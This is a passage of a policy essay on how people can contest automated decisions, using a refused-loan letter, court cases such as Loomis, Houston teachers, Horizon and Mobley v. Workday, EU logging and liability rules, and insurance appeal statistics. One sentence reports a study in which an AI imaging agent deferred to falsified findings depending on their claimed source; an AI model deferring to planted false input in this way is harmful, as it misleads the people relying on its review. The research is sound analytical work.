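> Thank you for your application. We assessed it carefully using advanced AI and a wide range of data, and we cannot offer you a loan at this time. Our system uses factors such as income, credit history and existing debts. We test it regularly for accuracy and fairness, and our staff oversee its decisions. Our privacy notice has more about how we use your information.

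The following role statement, in about 230 words, covers the items in the table:

> We refused your loan application of 12 October 2026 because your score was too low. Our AI credit-scoring system (version 4.2) estimated that day that you had a 73% chance of repaying, and we require 80%. The score decided the outcome, and no employee looked at your application. The system used your application form and your file from Northgate, a credit agency. We recalculated your score several times, leaving out one negative entry each time. Only one entry changed the result, a payment missed in March 2026. Without it, your score would have been 82%, and we would have approved the loan. If that payment was not yours, please tell us. We did not consider your rent payments or the reasons for any missed payment. The system is not always right. Last year it predicted that 8% of our borrowers would default,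 and 10% did. We do not know how many people we refused would have repaid, and we cannot say exactly how the system combines all your information. You can get a copy of your file, your score and the record of this decision, free of charge. You can also, free of charge, correct a mistake and have us recalculate your score, or send new evidence and ask for a review by an employee who can approve the loan. You can call us or reply to this letter, and we will answer within one month. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

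Every sentence in the poor letter could be true, but the bank could send the same letter to everyone it refuses. It mentions credit history but not the missed payment, so the applicant has no reason to suspect a mistake. "Our staff oversee its decisions" might mean only that a manager looks at monthly statistics. Under the ICO's draft, even spot checks do not count as the human review a person can request. The claims about accuracy and fairness encourage trust, but the reader cannot check them. The letter also offers no way to object.

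The second letter mentions the missed payment, which an account of only what the system and the staff did would have left out. The bank can identify that payment by rerunning the model on altered copies of the applicant's file. To prevent cherry-picking, it should decide in advance how to alter the file, in this case by removing each negative entry in turn. The applicant will still need the records to prove the mistake.

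Some applicants would get a less useful letter. If either of two late payments was enough to keep the score below 0.80, leaving out one at a time would not change the decision, so the bank would also have to test leaving out both. Someone with a short credit history and no negative entries might learn only their score, the threshold and a few test results. That person would have to rely more on new evidence and on a reviewer willing to depart from the score.

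### Length, gaming and false reassurance

The second letter is more than three times as long as the first, but it takes only about a minute to read and begins with the reason for the refusal. A bank that wanted a shorter letter could move the error rates and the explanation of what it doesn't know to a second page, but it should keep the missed payment and the ways to object on the first page. Most of the text would be the same for every applicant, so the extra cost would come mainly from running the tests and answering the people who reply.

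Those replies worry some of the experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed. One warned that if the agency did this properly, it would "be submerged by requests and contestation". The ICO expects fewer challenges, arguing that people challenge decisions unnecessarily when the information is unclear. Neither the expert nor the ICO gives figures. Perhaps clear explanations would change who objects more than how many people do. Once the bank has named the missed payment, a customer who did miss it may see no point in objecting, but one who paid on time will object at once.

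The second letter gives little help to anyone who wants to cheat, because it discloses the threshold and the effect of one past payment but not the formula. Disclosure is riskier in fraud detection, where an agency may have good reason to withhold some of its indicators. Even then, it can share the evidence against the person, which is what participants in the rental study wanted most. Secrecy can also lead people to act on wrong guesses about how a system works. An expert in Schmude and colleagues' study pointed out that people with no control over a system will "adapt their behavior to their interpretation of the algorithm".

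The most serious objection is that a clear and candid letter might be better than a vague one at persuading people to accept a wrong decision. The best protection is to give facts that recipients can check against what they already know, and to leave out general claims about how good the system is. This is a guess based on experiments with other kinds of explanation, so a bank should test its letter before relying on it.

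It could give volunteers invented files and refusal letters, with mistakes planted in half of the files, and count who objects:

benefit of the letter = share who object to wrong refusals − share who object to correct refusals

Suppose 30% of readers of the first letter object to wrong refusals and 25% object to correct ones, while 60% of readers of the second letter object to wrong refusals and 20% to correct ones. The second letter is much better, even if readers rate the first as more reassuring. Its benefit, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points, compared with 5 for the first.

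## Court cases: what access to records achieved

An applicant who gets a good letter knows what to dispute. But if the bank replies that its file is correct, the applicant needs evidence, and the bank holds most of it. Courts have faced the same problem in disputes over prison sentences, teachers' jobs, home care and missing cash.

### Stewart's survey of 168 cases

Stewart, who wants people to have a right to run tests on the system that refused them, also surveyed 168 lawsuits and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. In each, an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail. For the loan applicant, they would look like this:

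- Opacity: the bank gives no reason.
- Explanation without evidence: the bank mentions a missed payment but won't show the file.
- Evidence without a forum: the applicant has the file, but nobody will hear the complaint.
- A forum without standards: the bank has a complaints desk that can reject a complaint for any reason it likes.
- Standards without remedies: the bank agrees that the payment was a stranger's and leaves the refusal in place.

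Stewart argues that researchers and legislators have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four. The survey itself is mainly about the second, and its headline result is striking:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, people with some access to records succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), compared with 1 of 11 (9%) for people without it. The one success without access did not depend on evidence. California's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits, and reversed this in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

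Stewart also rated the explanations that organisations had given. Among people with access to evidence, about 94% succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. This is the most direct evidence we have that records matter more than explanations, although the crucial part, about people without access, rests on only those four cases.

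### How much the survey proves

Some of this gap would appear even if records made no difference, because Stewart classified borderline cases by how specific the claim was, and people who can make a specific claim probably have better cases to begin with. Full access meant having the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or enough similar cases to compare. Partial access meant having outputs or general patterns. In borderline cases, "the system penalizes applicants over 50" counted as partial access, while "the system is biased" counted as none.

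The success category is also broad, covering any settlement of at least $50,000, even though companies sometimes settle because a trial would cost more. It also includes Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case about hidden fees at the delivery company Grubhub. Neither reversed a decision about a particular person.

Stewart coded all the cases alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47. This shows consistency, but not that another coder would agree. The main results give 10 failures without access, but the list of cases has 13. Three of the 13 were claims against Uber or Lyft that failed because the contract required private arbitration, and two were complaints on which the FTC took no action, so no court weighed the evidence in those five. *People v. Wakefield*, a New York murder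 case, is also listed as a success that opened DNA software to the defence, but New York's highest court ruled against Wakefield in 2022.

One success in the 11 decided cases without access is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 41%. Another 17 cases without access are still going on. At the extreme, if all 17 succeeded and every ongoing case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it.

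Selection is the biggest problem, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Suppose 100 people have strong cases and 100 have weak ones, and that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second will win whether or not they get records. If 90 people with strong cases and 10 with weak ones obtain records, 82% of people with records will win and 18% of those without, even though the records made no difference. Stewart therefore does not claim that access causes success, and argues for it on grounds of fairness, because a claim should not fail just because the other side kept the evidence.

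### When the law blocks a claim whatever the records show

All six cases that failed with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), for example, victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped to spread the group's content. The court held that the law protected Facebook even if the algorithms worked as the plaintiffs said, so evidence about how they worked could not make the claim succeed.

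"Full access" overstates what the claimants had in these cases, because the courts dismissed them at an early stage, before the platforms had to hand over their internal records. But at that stage a US court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, which is better for the claimant than any set of records. In one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court relied on the limits of an anti-terrorism law, not on Section 230. The families there also lost because of what the law required, so Stewart's broader point still holds that records can establish what a system did, but a court must also have the power to act on it.

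### Loomis: the facts without the weights

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated his risk of reoffending as high on all three scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

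In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because the company that made the tool kept the tool's weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. Loomis had seen his scores and 21 questions and answers about his record, including a count of 12 arrests. The court reasoned that he could check those facts and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

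If one of the 12 arrests had belonged to another man, Loomis could have found the mistake with this access, but he could not find out whether COMPAS gave 12 arrests too much weight. He also could not tell how well the tool predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, because nobody had completed a study of its accuracy there.

It is unclear whether the weights would have helped him. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can test that because the judge had already seen the score. The Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS only as long as it does not determine whether someone can safely stay in the community. It also ordered that sentencing reports include warnings to judges about the secret weights, the lack of a Wisconsin study, possible unfairness to minorities and the need to keep checking the tool. These warnings might make judges more cautious,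 but they give defendants nothing new to argue with.

Stewart counts Loomis as having had no access. But Loomis saw his individual risk score, which counts as partial access under Stewart's own rules, and he also saw some of the inputs. Reclassifying one case would barely change the totals, but the inconsistency shows the risk of having one person code both access and outcome. A coder who knows that someone lost may be more likely to judge their records inadequate.

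### Houston: scores that nobody could check

A federal court in Texas reached a very different result a year later, in a case missing from Stewart's survey. Houston's school district had rated teachers with SAS software that compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The rating bands had strict cutoffs, so a teacher with an index of −2.01 fell into the lowest band and one with −1.99 did not, although the difference was meaningless.

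Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to repeat the analysis for the whole district at the district's expense. Repeating it might also change every other teacher's score.

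The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas compares the Houston teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court held in 1982 that hearing about the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for testing the samples. The district court reasoned that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test their own scores. It did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. It said that if secret algorithms made a fair process impossible, the remedy was to drop the policy and let the algorithms stay secret.

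The court let only the teachers' claim about fair process go to trial, and it did so because the records were missing. It never found that a particular score was wrong, and it threw out their separate claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district then settled, three years after the union had sued, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

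Both Loomis and the teachers relied on the constitutional right to due process. Loomis could check some of his inputs, and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence. The teachers could check very little, and the court did not believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore the score. Because the right binds only the government, an applicant refused by a private bank would have to rely on statutes instead.

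### Arkansas: correct answers, wrong hours

Arkansas pays for carers to visit people with disabilities at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using software that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire, and each group had a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

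Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours, and the litigation exposed two mistakes. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. People could not have found either mistake in their own files, because the answers there could all be correct. Finding the mistakes required comparing the software with the method it was supposed to implement. That method was a set of fixed rules that anyone with the code and enough patience could follow, so nobody had to interpret a neural network.

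Bellovin explains in *Contestability* that the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled against the state in 2017 because it had failed to give proper notice of its new method, not because of these discoveries. The state would have lost on that point even if the software had been perfect, and a government that gives proper notice can lawfully introduce bad software. Stewart fairly describes the case, known as *Ledgerwood*, as a success with full access, but the records and the legal victory were less closely connected than that label suggests.

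### Horizon: the accused without the error logs

The Post Office scandal in Britain is the gravest example of courts trusting computer records over the people they incriminated, though it did not involve AI. From 1999, Fujitsu supplied post office branches with accounting software called Horizon. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded the sum from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted as well. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

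English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants therefore had to find evidence of a fault, but the fault records belonged to Fujitsu. Seema Misra, whom the Post Office accused of stealing about £74,000, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data. The trial went ahead without it, and in 2010 she went to prison while pregnant. Lee Castleton had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000.

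Around 550 sub-postmasters sued together. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, and thousands of internal fault reports. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Stewart lists that judgment and an earlier one in the same litigation as successes with full access. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving the claimants roughly £20,000 each.

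Evidence of bugs in Horizon did not prove that a particular shortfall was false, just as a model's mistake about one applicant does not show that it was wrong about another. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in 2021 by asking whether each trial had been fair. It quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had relied on Horizon data to prosecute people without properly investigating or disclosing the system's problems. It upheld three others in which the case had not depended on Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

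The Horizon cases suggest that the party that controls the records should have to show that the system was working. A bank that loses its logs, for example, should not benefit from a presumption that its software was right.

### Mobley v. Workday: records that belong to someone else

The evidence in the Horizon cases was in one place, but evidence about hiring software is spread between a vendor and thousands of employers. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a human resources software company, and was rejected every time. He and other applicants are suing Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

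The applicants asked for two kinds of records that would help to answer that question, and in May 2026 the court refused both. The first was data about the people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract gives ownership of this data to the employer, so the court found that Workday did not control it. A judge then asked for a second look at whether Workday possessed the data anyway, since it was on Workday's servers. In July 2026 the court ruled that it did not. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports the court's finding that the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid the company to enter freely.

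The other request was for Workday's own bias tests of one of its tools. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court held these tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants had argued that privilege protects what lawyers and clients say about data, but not the underlying facts. Their objection is reasonable, because a company that sends every bias test through its lawyers can learn a lot about its software that nobody else will see.

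More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. In a filing of 10 November, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The applicants can subpoena employers for data, but more than 11,500 organisations use the software. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due on 9 March 2027.

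A loan applicant could face a similar problem if the bank says the score belongs to its supplier and the supplier says the file belongs to the bank. The bank's contract with its supplier should therefore cover records as well as explanations.

### The records a challenge needs

Seven kinds of records would cover most disputes about a score. The table shows what each would contain for the loan and which mistake it could reveal.

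| Record | In the loan example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the inputs | The file exactly as the model received it on 12 October | The stranger's missed payment |
| Source of each value | The payment came from Northgate, which matched people by name alone | How the wrong entry got in, and who has to correct it |
| Model version | Version 4.2 | The bank used an outdated version, or checked the complaint with a different one |
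| Output | 0.73 | The score in the letter is not the one the model produced |
| Threshold | 0.80, with the policy that set it | The software applied a different threshold from the bank's policy |
| Reviewer's log | Nobody opened the file | The bank claims a human review that never happened |
| Comparable cases | Decisions on people with similar files | Staff overlook one missed payment for some customers but not others |

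The snapshot has to be taken at the time of the decision. If Northgate corrected its file in November, a copy from December would not contain the error, and the applicant could not show what had gone wrong. With a language model, the snapshot should include the full prompt and any documents the model retrieved, and the bank needs continued access to the same version of the model. The Horizon case suggests an eighth record, a list of faults that the deployer or its supplier knows about.

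Comparable cases are harder to provide than the other records because they contain other people's data. A bank can remove names, but in a small town a salary and a job title may be enough to identify someone. A regulator or an expert bound to secrecy may therefore have to make the comparison.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, EU law will require some of these records for AI systems used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules in financial services law.

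The logs may contain less than an applicant needs. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A lender could perhaps comply without keeping a complete copy of every file. The six-month retention period is also short. The Post Office disputes lasted many years, and Stewart would require records to be kept for three years.

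The Act lets authorities demand logs from providers but gives the person concerned no right to see them. The applicant would have to use the GDPR, which covers personal data in a log but not necessarily the threshold or the model version.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses the problem of missing evidence more directly. Once someone who suffered harm has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

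A second presumption applies when a claimant has the evidence but still faces excessive difficulty in proving the case because the product is so complex. The court can then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer may try to prove otherwise. A claimant could therefore win without anyone interpreting the model.

This is roughly the reverse of the presumption that helped to convict sub-postmasters, but it will not help someone who was denied a loan. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. It also covers damage to property and to personal data files, but under its recitals, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A patient who had a stroke after faulty triage software sent them home might be able to use the directive,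 but a rejected job applicant could not.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered more of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, and presume a causal link in some of them. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid new calls for legislation. But Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

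### Reviewing secrets behind closed doors

Companies often resist disclosure by citing trade secrets. A court can then read the material in private, as the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling requires, or let the other side's experts see it on condition that they keep it confidential. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, to give the defence's experts the source code under a protective order.

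A source code review can be useless if the conditions are too restrictive. TrueAllele's developer had offered to let an expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes. The program had about 170,000 lines, and by one estimate in the case, reading them that way would take eight and a half years. To do a useful review, an expert needs a searchable copy of the code, the ability to run the program and enough time.

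Closed review may also require the person affected to accept a conclusion without seeing the reasons. For a credit score, a good compromise is to give the applicant their whole file, the score and the threshold, and keep only the formula confidential. Only the applicant can recognise that a payment in the file is someone else's, while an expert is better placed to check the formula.

### When records need an expert, or the model itself

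Records alone are enough when the person can recognise a factual error in them and the rule linking that fact to the decision is clear. If a bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment in the past year, the applicant only has to prove that the missed payment was someone else's. If the bank uses a score instead, somebody also has to run a what-if query with the corrected record to see whether the decision would change.

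Bellovin says that access to source code may be necessary but is not sufficient, and that a challenger would also need the training data. Even where the code and training data do not explain a decision, an expert could use them to look for a coding mistake like the ones in Arkansas, or to find that the bank had trained its model on mislabelled loans. A working copy of the model is often more useful than either, because the expert can test it directly.

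The Houston case shows a limit of that method. Each teacher's score depended on everyone else's data, so a teacher who could rerun only their own part of the calculation would have learned little. The same problem arises when an employer ranks applicants against each other. To find out whether a corrected CV would have reached the top 20, someone has to rank the whole pool again.

Expert help may be the scarcest resource. In Stewart's survey, government agencies obtained evidence in every resolved case they brought, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer brought most of the cases in which no evidence was obtained. Someone refused a loan of a few thousand dollars will not hire a statistician to examine the bank's repayment data. If the file is correct but the model is wrong, that person will probably need help from a regulator, a consumer group or thousands of other applicants with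 the same complaint.

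## Appeal statistics and reviewer experiments: what a second decision achieves

Records can prove that the missed payment was someone else's, but the refusal stands until someone decides the application again. Whether this second decision helps depends largely on how independent it is of the first. Evidence about this comes from insurance appeals, social media disputes and experiments on reviewers.

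### Four ways to decide again

The easiest way to re-evaluate a decision is to run the same model on corrected data, as in the loan applicant's what-if query. This fixes mistakes in the file but not in the model, so the second run will still apply a bad scoring rule.

The bank could also run a different model on the application. If an equally accurate model approves the applicant, a person should review the file. Agreement between the two models is less informative, because they may share a mistake. An AI reviewer can also defer to what it is told. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that when an AI agent that reads medical images was given false findings, how readily it deferred to them depended on their supposed source.

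Bank staff who reconsider a refused loan can take into account information the model wasn't given, such as ten years of rent payments. But they may be loyal to the bank because they work for it. An outside body or a court doesn't have that loyalty, but it is slower and usually relies on the bank for the case file.

| Who or what decides again | What it could put right for a loan applicant | What it could miss |
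|---|---|---|
| The same model, with corrected data | A stranger's missed payment | A scoring rule that punishes one late payment too heavily |
| A different model | A refusal peculiar to one model | A mistake both models learned from the same data |
| The bank's staff | Rent payments that the model ignored | Errors that staff accept because the score supports them |
| An outside body or court | A refusal that the bank defends out of self-interest | Anything the bank does not send |

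### A court that makes its own decision

An invented case in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* shows how much an outside decision can achieve. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest" without further reasons. Scholars from several countries explain what would happen next under their own law. Zußner and Wang (2026) cover Austria and China in *Case 2*.

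In Austria the refusal is unlawful because the authority gave inadequate reasons. Ms Tramp must be able to understand which factors led to the refusal, but she does not need the source code, and the file does not have to contain it. The authority cannot make up for the missing reasons later. The administrative court must then assess her case itself and give its own reasons, whether or not an algorithm was involved in the refusal.

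The program's opacity hardly matters to this outcome. The court asks whether Ms Tramp meets the legal conditions for a licence, and it can answer that without knowing why the program's result went against her. This works because the law sets conditions for the court to apply. The law does not usually say who must get a bank loan, so a court reviewing the refusal in the running example would have little to apply except the bank's own policy.

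Other legal systems do less for Ms Tramp. In China, she could reject the decision and ask the authority to decide again with human involvement. According to the chapter on EU law, the Court of Justice would probably annul a refusal like hers. Annulment alone would not give her a licence, and she might have to wait for the same authority to reconsider.

### What a right to contest could specify

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They describe four types of contestation right, which differ in two respects. A contestation rule sets out details such as deadlines in advance, whereas a contestation standard says only that people may contest and leaves the details for later. A right can also be purely procedural, or it can include the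 grounds on which a challenge should succeed. For a loan, the four types might look like this:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The applicant has 30 days to complain, and the bank has 30 days to answer | The same deadlines apply, and the bank must approve the loan if corrected data lifts the score above the threshold |
| **Standard** | The applicant may contest a refusal | The applicant may contest a refusal, and the bank must reverse it if it was unfair |

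The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a procedural standard. A bank might try to satisfy it with a complaints desk that has no criteria for judging complaints. A rule that lists the grounds for contesting a decision is much harder to evade, but it covers only the complaints that legislators foresaw. The rule in the table would help the applicant whose record includes a stranger's missed payment, but not someone whose rent payments the model ignored. It therefore seems best to have a strict rule for data errors and a looser standard for new evidence.

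*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) adds that the deployer, not the person affected, should bear the burden of proof. It also cites work by Lyons and colleagues on what a policy has to settle, including who may bring a challenge and what type of review follows. For example, if only the applicant may bring a challenge, a consumer group that finds the same mistake in 500 files cannot challenge it.

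### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best data on appeals comes from US health insurance. Many insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. In Medicare Advantage, a public health programme mainly for older people that private insurers run, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to a KFF analysis that the American Hospital Association summarises in *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*.

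A newer analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025:

| Type of cover | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans, which people buy themselves | 18% | 43% |

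The two analyses cover different insurers and requests, so the 67% does not show that appeals have become less successful since 2024. Neither analysis separates automated decisions from human ones, so the figures are evidence about appeals in general rather than about AI.

A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no such step. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has suggested that insurers may check their denials more carefully at the first appeal when they expect outside review. If so, outside review also helps many patients whose cases never reach the independent reviewer. The markets differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot prove this effect.

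Appeals also succeed more often for some types of care than for others. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay. Insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed. AHA reports that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals.

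European social media users can appeal to the platform itself and also to certified outside bodies. About 30% of the 165 million decisions that people contested within the platforms ended in a reversal, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the outside bodies, which made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026:

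| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| Received no content and found for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre's headline figure is that it disagreed with platforms 59% of the time, counting only cases where it saw the content. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 17% of all decisions were wins after a real review. The other wins were defaults, most of which had little practical effect. More than 5,000 eligible complaints concerned suspended accounts, and the Centre could review fewer than 150 of them because the platforms sent so few of the records an outside reviewer needs to re-evaluate a decision.

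### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to read a 95% overturn rate as proof that 95% of denials were wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, and reviewers make mistakes of their own. Suppose that a share e of all refusals are wrong. Of the people wrongly refused, a share a₁ appeal, and of the people rightly refused, a share a₂ do. The reviewer reverses a share c of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, a share m of the right ones. Then

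overturn rate = [e·a₁·c + (1 − e)·a₂·m] / [e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₂]

If a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of those 100 appeal along with 2% of the other 900, it receives 68 appeals. A perfect reviewer reverses the 50 wrong refusals among them, so the overturn rate is 74%, although only 10% of all the refusals were wrong. At another bank, half of all refusals might be wrong, with everyone equally likely to appeal and a timid reviewer who corrects only one wrong refusal in five. Its overturn rate would be 10%, so it would look far better than the first bank in a published table of overturn rates, despite its 50% error rate.

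A reversal may also happen because the appeal included evidence that the first decision maker never had. KFF points out that a high overturn rate could mean that the original requests lacked the necessary documents. In that case, the denials might have been reasonable when the insurer made them.

The nursing facility figures show that an overturn rate can establish little about how many denials were wrong. Insurers reversed 95% of the 18% of denials that people appealed, which is about 17% of all denials. If every appeal reached the right result, at least 17% of denials were wrong, but nobody reviewed the other 82%, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. HHS OIG is suitably careful, concluding that insurers denied some people necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

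To learn its error rate, a deployer has to review a random sample of all its refusals, including those that nobody contested. If it checked 200 and found 20 wrong, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 6% and 15%.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's data. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials that people appealed. The estate of the patient Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs are suing both companies in a federal court in Minnesota, in a prominent case over AI and health cover. They say the companies used nH Predict, a program that projects how long someone will need care, to deny cover in breach of their insurance contracts. The company says the program is only a guide to the care a patient may need, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid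 to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* from the trade news outlet Becker's.

The court has not decided who is right. The main statements about the case have very different standing:

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| nH Predict took the place of doctors in decisions to deny cover | The patients allege it, the company denies it, and the court has not ruled |
| Managers wanted stays to be within 1% of the length the program projected | The news outlet STAT reported it from internal documents |
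| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | US Senate staff reported it, and the court cited it when ruling on disclosure |
| naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals | A company declaration says so, and the court accepted it for the disclosure ruling |
| The patients may sue for breach of contract | The court ruled so |

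The reported 1% target comes from InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, and the rest of the table comes mainly from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Even if the Senate staff's figure is right, a rise in denials after the company adopted a program does not show that the program caused it.

The appeal figures do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict either. The 97% figure covers people seeking admission to a nursing facility, whereas the lawsuit is about decisions to stop paying for people already there. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, but on the evidence before the court, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of hospital.

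The surviving legal claims allege that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on members' insurance claims, so the court has to establish who actually decided. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what an internal AI review board wrote about it. The court did not require the source code, the underlying data or the program's rules, which it considered irrelevant to whether the company broke its promise.

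The case is still at an early stage. In May the court reset the deadlines for asking it to certify a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over a claim for overpaid premiums (patients' *Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### Reviewers who copy the machine

Suppose a deployer wrongly refuses 1,000 people and only 10 of them appeal. A reviewer who takes a fresh look at every case corrects 80% of the mistakes and helps eight people. A second reviewer follows the machine in half the cases, which upholds five wrong refusals, and corrects 80% of the other five, which helps four people. Neither reviewer helps the 990 people who didn't appeal. If 100 people appealed, even the second reviewer would help 40, so making appeals easier can matter more than finding a better reviewer.

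Whether copying half the time is realistic is a question about automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong on purpose. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* gives the results:

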